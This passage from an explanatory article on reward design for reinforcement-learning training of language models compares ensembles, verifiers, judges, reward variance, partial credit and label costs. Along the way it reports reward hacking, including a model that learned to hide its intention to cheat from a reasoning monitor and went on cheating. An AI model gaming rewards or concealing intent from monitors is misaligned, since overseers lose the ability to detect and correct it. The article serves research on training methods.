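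*Ensembles* use several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues gave each response the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Both methods reduced over-optimization in reinforcement learning, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it in their tests without reducing performance. However, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that policies could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. An ensemble therefore helps with errors that vary between its members, but not with a bias in the preference data they all learned from.

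Developers can also collect new judgements on the policy's latest behaviour and retrain the reward model. In Christiano and colleagues' *Pong* experiments, agents played endless rallies when the reward model was trained only on early clips. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that over-optimization tended to decrease over repeated rounds of retraining, but so did the gains from each round.

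Stricter checks can remove an error at its source, but a second opinion isn't always stricter. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based check of maths answers with a small language-model judge. They also tried a combination in which the judge could overrule the rule-based check's rejections. These are average scores on six maths tests:

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based check | Judge alone | Rule-based check with appeals |
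|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% |

Rule-based checks reject many correct answers. In one dataset that Cai and colleagues cite, over 38% of the answers rejected by such a check were correct. Even so, three of the four models did better with the rule-based check alone than when a judge could overturn its rejections, probably because the judge also let wrong answers through. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) similarly found that accepting failures did more harm than rejecting successes when agents learned from a vision-language model's rewards. Rejecting a success leaves the agent with less to learn from, but it doesn't reinforce the wrong behavior as accepting a failure does.

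This rule has exceptions. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which recovering wrongly rejected maths answers improved training. They also show that, leaving aside format penalties, if a verifier makes the same mistake for a whole group, swapping the two error rates does not change GRPO's advantages.

A model can also learn to game a stricter check. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The monitor detected more cheating when it wasn't part of the reward.

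## When does a rough, frequent reward beat an accurate, rare one?

Even a reward with no errors can lead to slow learning if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. A less accurate reward that separates those answers more clearly may improve the policy sooner, even when the policy is measured by the true standard. This comparison covers only rewards that give one score to a whole attempt, since credit for single steps has its own drawbacks.

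### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish two properties of a reward model. *Accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. *Reward variance* measures how far apart its scores are for answers that the current policy writes:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

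Here *y* and *y*′ are two independent answers to the same prompt *x*. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* = 0.01.

Unlike reward noise, reward variance comes from differences between answers, which are what the policy learns from.

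Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the time *t* that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

$$t\ge C\cdot\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is averaged over the training prompts, with answers from the starting policy. *C* depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the drift penalty and the network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. This minimum applies to improving the true reward as well as the reward model's own scores.

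The proof starts from an earlier result that the policy gradient shrinks as reward variance falls. A small gradient alone doesn't prove that learning is slow, because it might grow quickly after the first few updates. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the gradient's rate of change is also small when the variance is low.

Multiplying every score by 10 would raise their variance 100-fold without giving the policy any new information, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. In preliminary tests, larger scores didn't change the pattern of results, probably because they also magnify the sampling noise in each update.

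### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, a fair one 89.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the true reward at first rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(g(y)-\bar g\big)$$

where *r* is the training reward, *g* is the true reward, and the bars mark their averages under the policy. The table compares three training rewards:

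| Training reward | Good | Fair | Bad | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.023 | 0.0040 |
| Accurate model | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.00013 |
| Rough model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.090 | 0.0081 |

The accurate model scores the bad answer well apart from the others, but the policy rarely produces that answer. It scores the two common answers only 0.02 apart. The rough model wrongly ranks the bad answer above the fair one, but this does almost no harm while bad answers are rare. It improves the policy about 64 times as fast as the accurate model at first, and twice as fast as the true reward.

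The result reverses if the starting policy gives a fair answer half the time, a bad one 49.9% of the time and a good one 0.1% of the time. The rough model moves the policy towards bad answers, and the true reward falls. The accurate model's variance rises to 0.24, and it improves the policy quickly. Theorem 3 in Razin and colleagues' paper shows more generally that which reward model works better can depend on the starting policy.

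Their Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes it rise quickly. The second model gives a high score to one good answer and orders the rest wrongly. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of that answer.

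Accuracy isn't harmful in itself, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. Accuracy matters more when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers counts in that case, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The proofs simplify training by assuming very small updates and exact gradients, as if the learner could average over every possible answer. Theorems 2 and 3 also assume that each answer has its own parameter, whereas in a language model a change that favours one answer affects many others.

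GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so in a group with only good and fair answers, the accurate model's gap of 0.02 would produce the same weights as a gap of 1. Low variance is then less of a problem, but a random error of about 0.02 in the scores would affect the weights as much as the real gap.

### Tests with language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several rewards. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. They trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

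The sixth model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. The model trained only on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.63 and ranked 66% of such answers correctly. The true reward had a variance of 0.26. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

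These are the correlations with improvement after one pass:

| Property of the reward model | Rise in training reward | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy arise partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. The exact figures mean little with so few reward models. More usefully, variance and accuracy together predicted the rise in the true reward better than either did alone.

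The advantage of the learned rewards was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward while drifting less from the starting policy.

A further experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several language models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the true reward. High variance therefore makes training fast, but the reward must still be accurate enough for training to raise the true reward.

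### When a pass or a fail is enough

A pass/fail reward from a reliable verifier has no errors, but its variance is low when success is rare. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this in two puzzles. The model receives a picture of a puzzle and generates a video of the solution, which a program checks. In Maze, the video must show a path to the goal that doesn't cross any walls. In FlowFree, it must join pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't overlap.

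The researchers first trained the model on videos of correct solutions, then used a form of GRPO with 16 videos per puzzle. They compared a pass/fail reward with one that gives partial credit. In FlowFree, for example, keeping the original dots in place counted for 35% of the partial-credit score, and filling the grid counted for 20%. Both rewards give one score to the whole video.

| Training | Maze | FlowFree |
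|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.1% | 2.4% |
| More training on correct solutions | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Pass/fail reward, 1,000 updates | 72.9% | 2.5% |
| Partial credit | 72.2% | 7.9% |

In Maze, partial credit did about as well as the pass/fail reward, and with 1,000 test puzzles the small difference could be chance. In FlowFree, the model solved almost no puzzles with the pass/fail reward. Partial credit more than tripled its success rate, but it still failed on more than nine puzzles in ten.

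Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model succeeds. If all puzzles in a game were equally hard, about 0.1% of Maze groups and 68% of FlowFree groups would have no differences to learn from at the start. Almost a third of FlowFree groups would still have a success to learn from, so the groups without differences may not be the whole explanation. The successes may also be concentrated in a few easy puzzles, where the model has little left to learn.

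### Behaviour the model almost never shows

Partial credit can also help a language model learn something it rarely does. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two narrow tasks. In one, a model had to produce a particular 68-character film quotation. The partial-credit reward was based on *edit distance*, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the exact quotation.

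The other task was a single competition maths problem with the answer 117. A language model checked each attempt for five milestones and gave 0.05 to 0.25 points for each one reached, up to a total of 0.6. The right answer earned 1 point. The answer 118, which comes from counting one solution twice, earned 0.6. An attempt that repeated earlier steps without reaching the answer lost 0.3 points, so that the policy couldn't collect credit that way.

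| Task and model | Before training | Pass/fail reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Maths problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that was extremely unlikely at the start. The results support this for rare behaviour, but not for behaviour that is practically absent. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, failed with both rewards, as did every model that the researchers had first trained to avoid the target.

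On the maths problem, one of these suppressed models earned an average reward of about 0.6 but never gave the right answer. That is the most a wrong solution can earn, so partial credit apparently improved the model as much as it could.

A pass/fail reward has no fixed success rate below which it stops working. It worked almost perfectly for a quotation that Qwen2-7B produced 3.5% of the time, but helped little with a maths problem that another model solved 3.9% of the time.

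Partial credit can also make the policy's output less exact. A quotation with one wrong letter earns 1 − 1/68 = 0.985, so the policy gains little by correcting it. A model that had first learned the quotation from examples later matched the exact text less often when trained with partial credit than with the pass/fail reward.

The maths result comes from one problem, and someone had to write the milestones for it. Anyone who knows a solution well enough to do that could also show it to the model. After training on the correct solution, the model solved the problem 26.6% of the time, and a pass/fail reward then raised this to 85.9%. The difference from 92.2% could be chance, since each figure comes from 128 attempts. Partial credit is more useful when the same scoring rule works for many problems, as in FlowFree.

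### Using a reward model inside a verifier's groups

Developers don't have to choose between a verifier and a reward model. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduce HERO, which uses a verifier to separate accepted answers from rejected ones and a reward model to rank the answers within each group. If *u* is an answer's position between the lowest score in its group (0) and the highest (1), its reward is

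$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u&\text{if the verifier rejects it}\\(1-\beta)+2\beta u&\text{if the verifier accepts it}\end{cases}$$

Suppose α and β are both 0.05. Three rejected answers with reward-model scores of 1, 3 and 5 get rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Two accepted answers with scores of 2 and 4 get 0.95 and 1.05. The answer with the highest score was rejected, so it gets a far smaller reward than either accepted answer.

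The design makes sense because the two sources make different mistakes. On 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check, one rule-based verifier recognized 68.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold recognized 91.7% of the correct answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 maths problems at a time. These are average scores on tests with answers that are easy or hard to check:

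| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems: easy tests | Hard tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

When the training problems were easy to check, the verifier alone worked better than the reward model alone. When they were hard to check, the policy trained with the reward model scored 7.7 points higher on the easy tests than the one trained with the verifier, which did slightly worse on those tests than it had before training. A verifier that rejects many correct answers is neither very accurate nor very informative, so a rough reward can beat it more easily.

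HERO did best in all four columns. Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers, which on its own raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on a hard one. This fits the problem with GRPO at low pass rates, because ranking gives it differences to learn from even when every answer in a group fails. Increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters brought no clear further gain.

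Some of HERO's improvement comes not from ranking but from giving more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary more. Without this weighting, the average on the easy tests fell from 62.0 to 60.8. The verifier also offers less protection than it appears to in groups where every answer fails. GRPO's usual formula divides by the standard deviation, which would stretch rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 to full-sized weights. The reward model would then determine the whole update, and any systematic mistakes in its scores would be included.

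### Cheap labels or accurate ones

When each reward costs money, a developer can buy a few accurate labels or many noisy ones. In Corollary 2, Timor and colleagues consider a fixed budget for labels. If labelling one rollout costs *c* and leaves noise with variance σ²(*c*), the budget pays for a number of rollouts proportional to 1/*c*. The limit on the variance that label noise adds to the update is then proportional to

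$$\Phi(c)=c\,\sigma^2(c)$$

so the best price is the one that makes this product smallest. If doubling the price cuts the noise variance to less than half, the most accurate labels are best. If it leaves more than half, the cheapest are best. Averaging independent judgements is exactly on the border, because two judgements cost twice as much and halve the variance. If some noise remains however much the developer pays, and the rest falls in proportion to 1/*c*, the cheapest labels are again best.

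Corollary 2 leaves out the cost of generating the rollout and the variance that remains even with perfect labels, both of which can change the decision. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 across the policy's answers. An accurate label costs 9 and has no noise, while a rough one costs 1 and adds noise with a variance of 2. Under Corollary 2 alone, the accurate label would always be the better choice, because its Φ is 9 × 0 = 0 and the rough label's is 1 × 2 = 2.

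If noise in the update is roughly proportional to the total variance of the observed reward, a fairer comparison multiplies that variance by the full cost of one labelled rollout:

| Cost of generating a rollout | Accurate labels | Cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 9) × 1 = 10 | (1 + 1) × 3 = 6 |
| 3 | (3 + 9) × 1 = 12 | (3 + 1) × 3 = 12 |
| 20 | (20 + 9) × 1 = 29 | (20 + 1) × 3 = 63 |

For a fixed budget, rough labels give a lower-variance estimate of the average reward when rollouts cost little, and accurate labels do when rollouts cost a lot. For example, assume an accurate label costs 9 and a rough one costs 1, and that the variance per rollout is 1 with accurate labels and 3 with rough ones. If a rollout costs 1, a budget of 600 pays for 60 rollouts with accurate labels or 300 with rough ones. The variance of the average reward is 1/60 = 0.017 with accurate labels and 3/300 = 0.010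 with rough ones, so rough labels are better. If a rollout costs 20, a budget of 609 pays for 21 rollouts with accurate labels or 29 with rough ones. The variances are then 1/21 = 0.048 and 3/29 = 0.103, so accurate labels are better. The two are equal when a rollout costs 3.

Cheap labels therefore suit short answers that a model can generate in large numbers. When a robot attempts a long task, or an agent works on a computer for an hour, the label may be a small part of the total cost. A cheaper, less accurate label would then save little and waste an expensive rollout.

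This calculation holds only when the label errors are noise rather than bias. If the rough labels are also biased towards long answers, for example, accurate labels can be the better choice even when rollouts cost 1.
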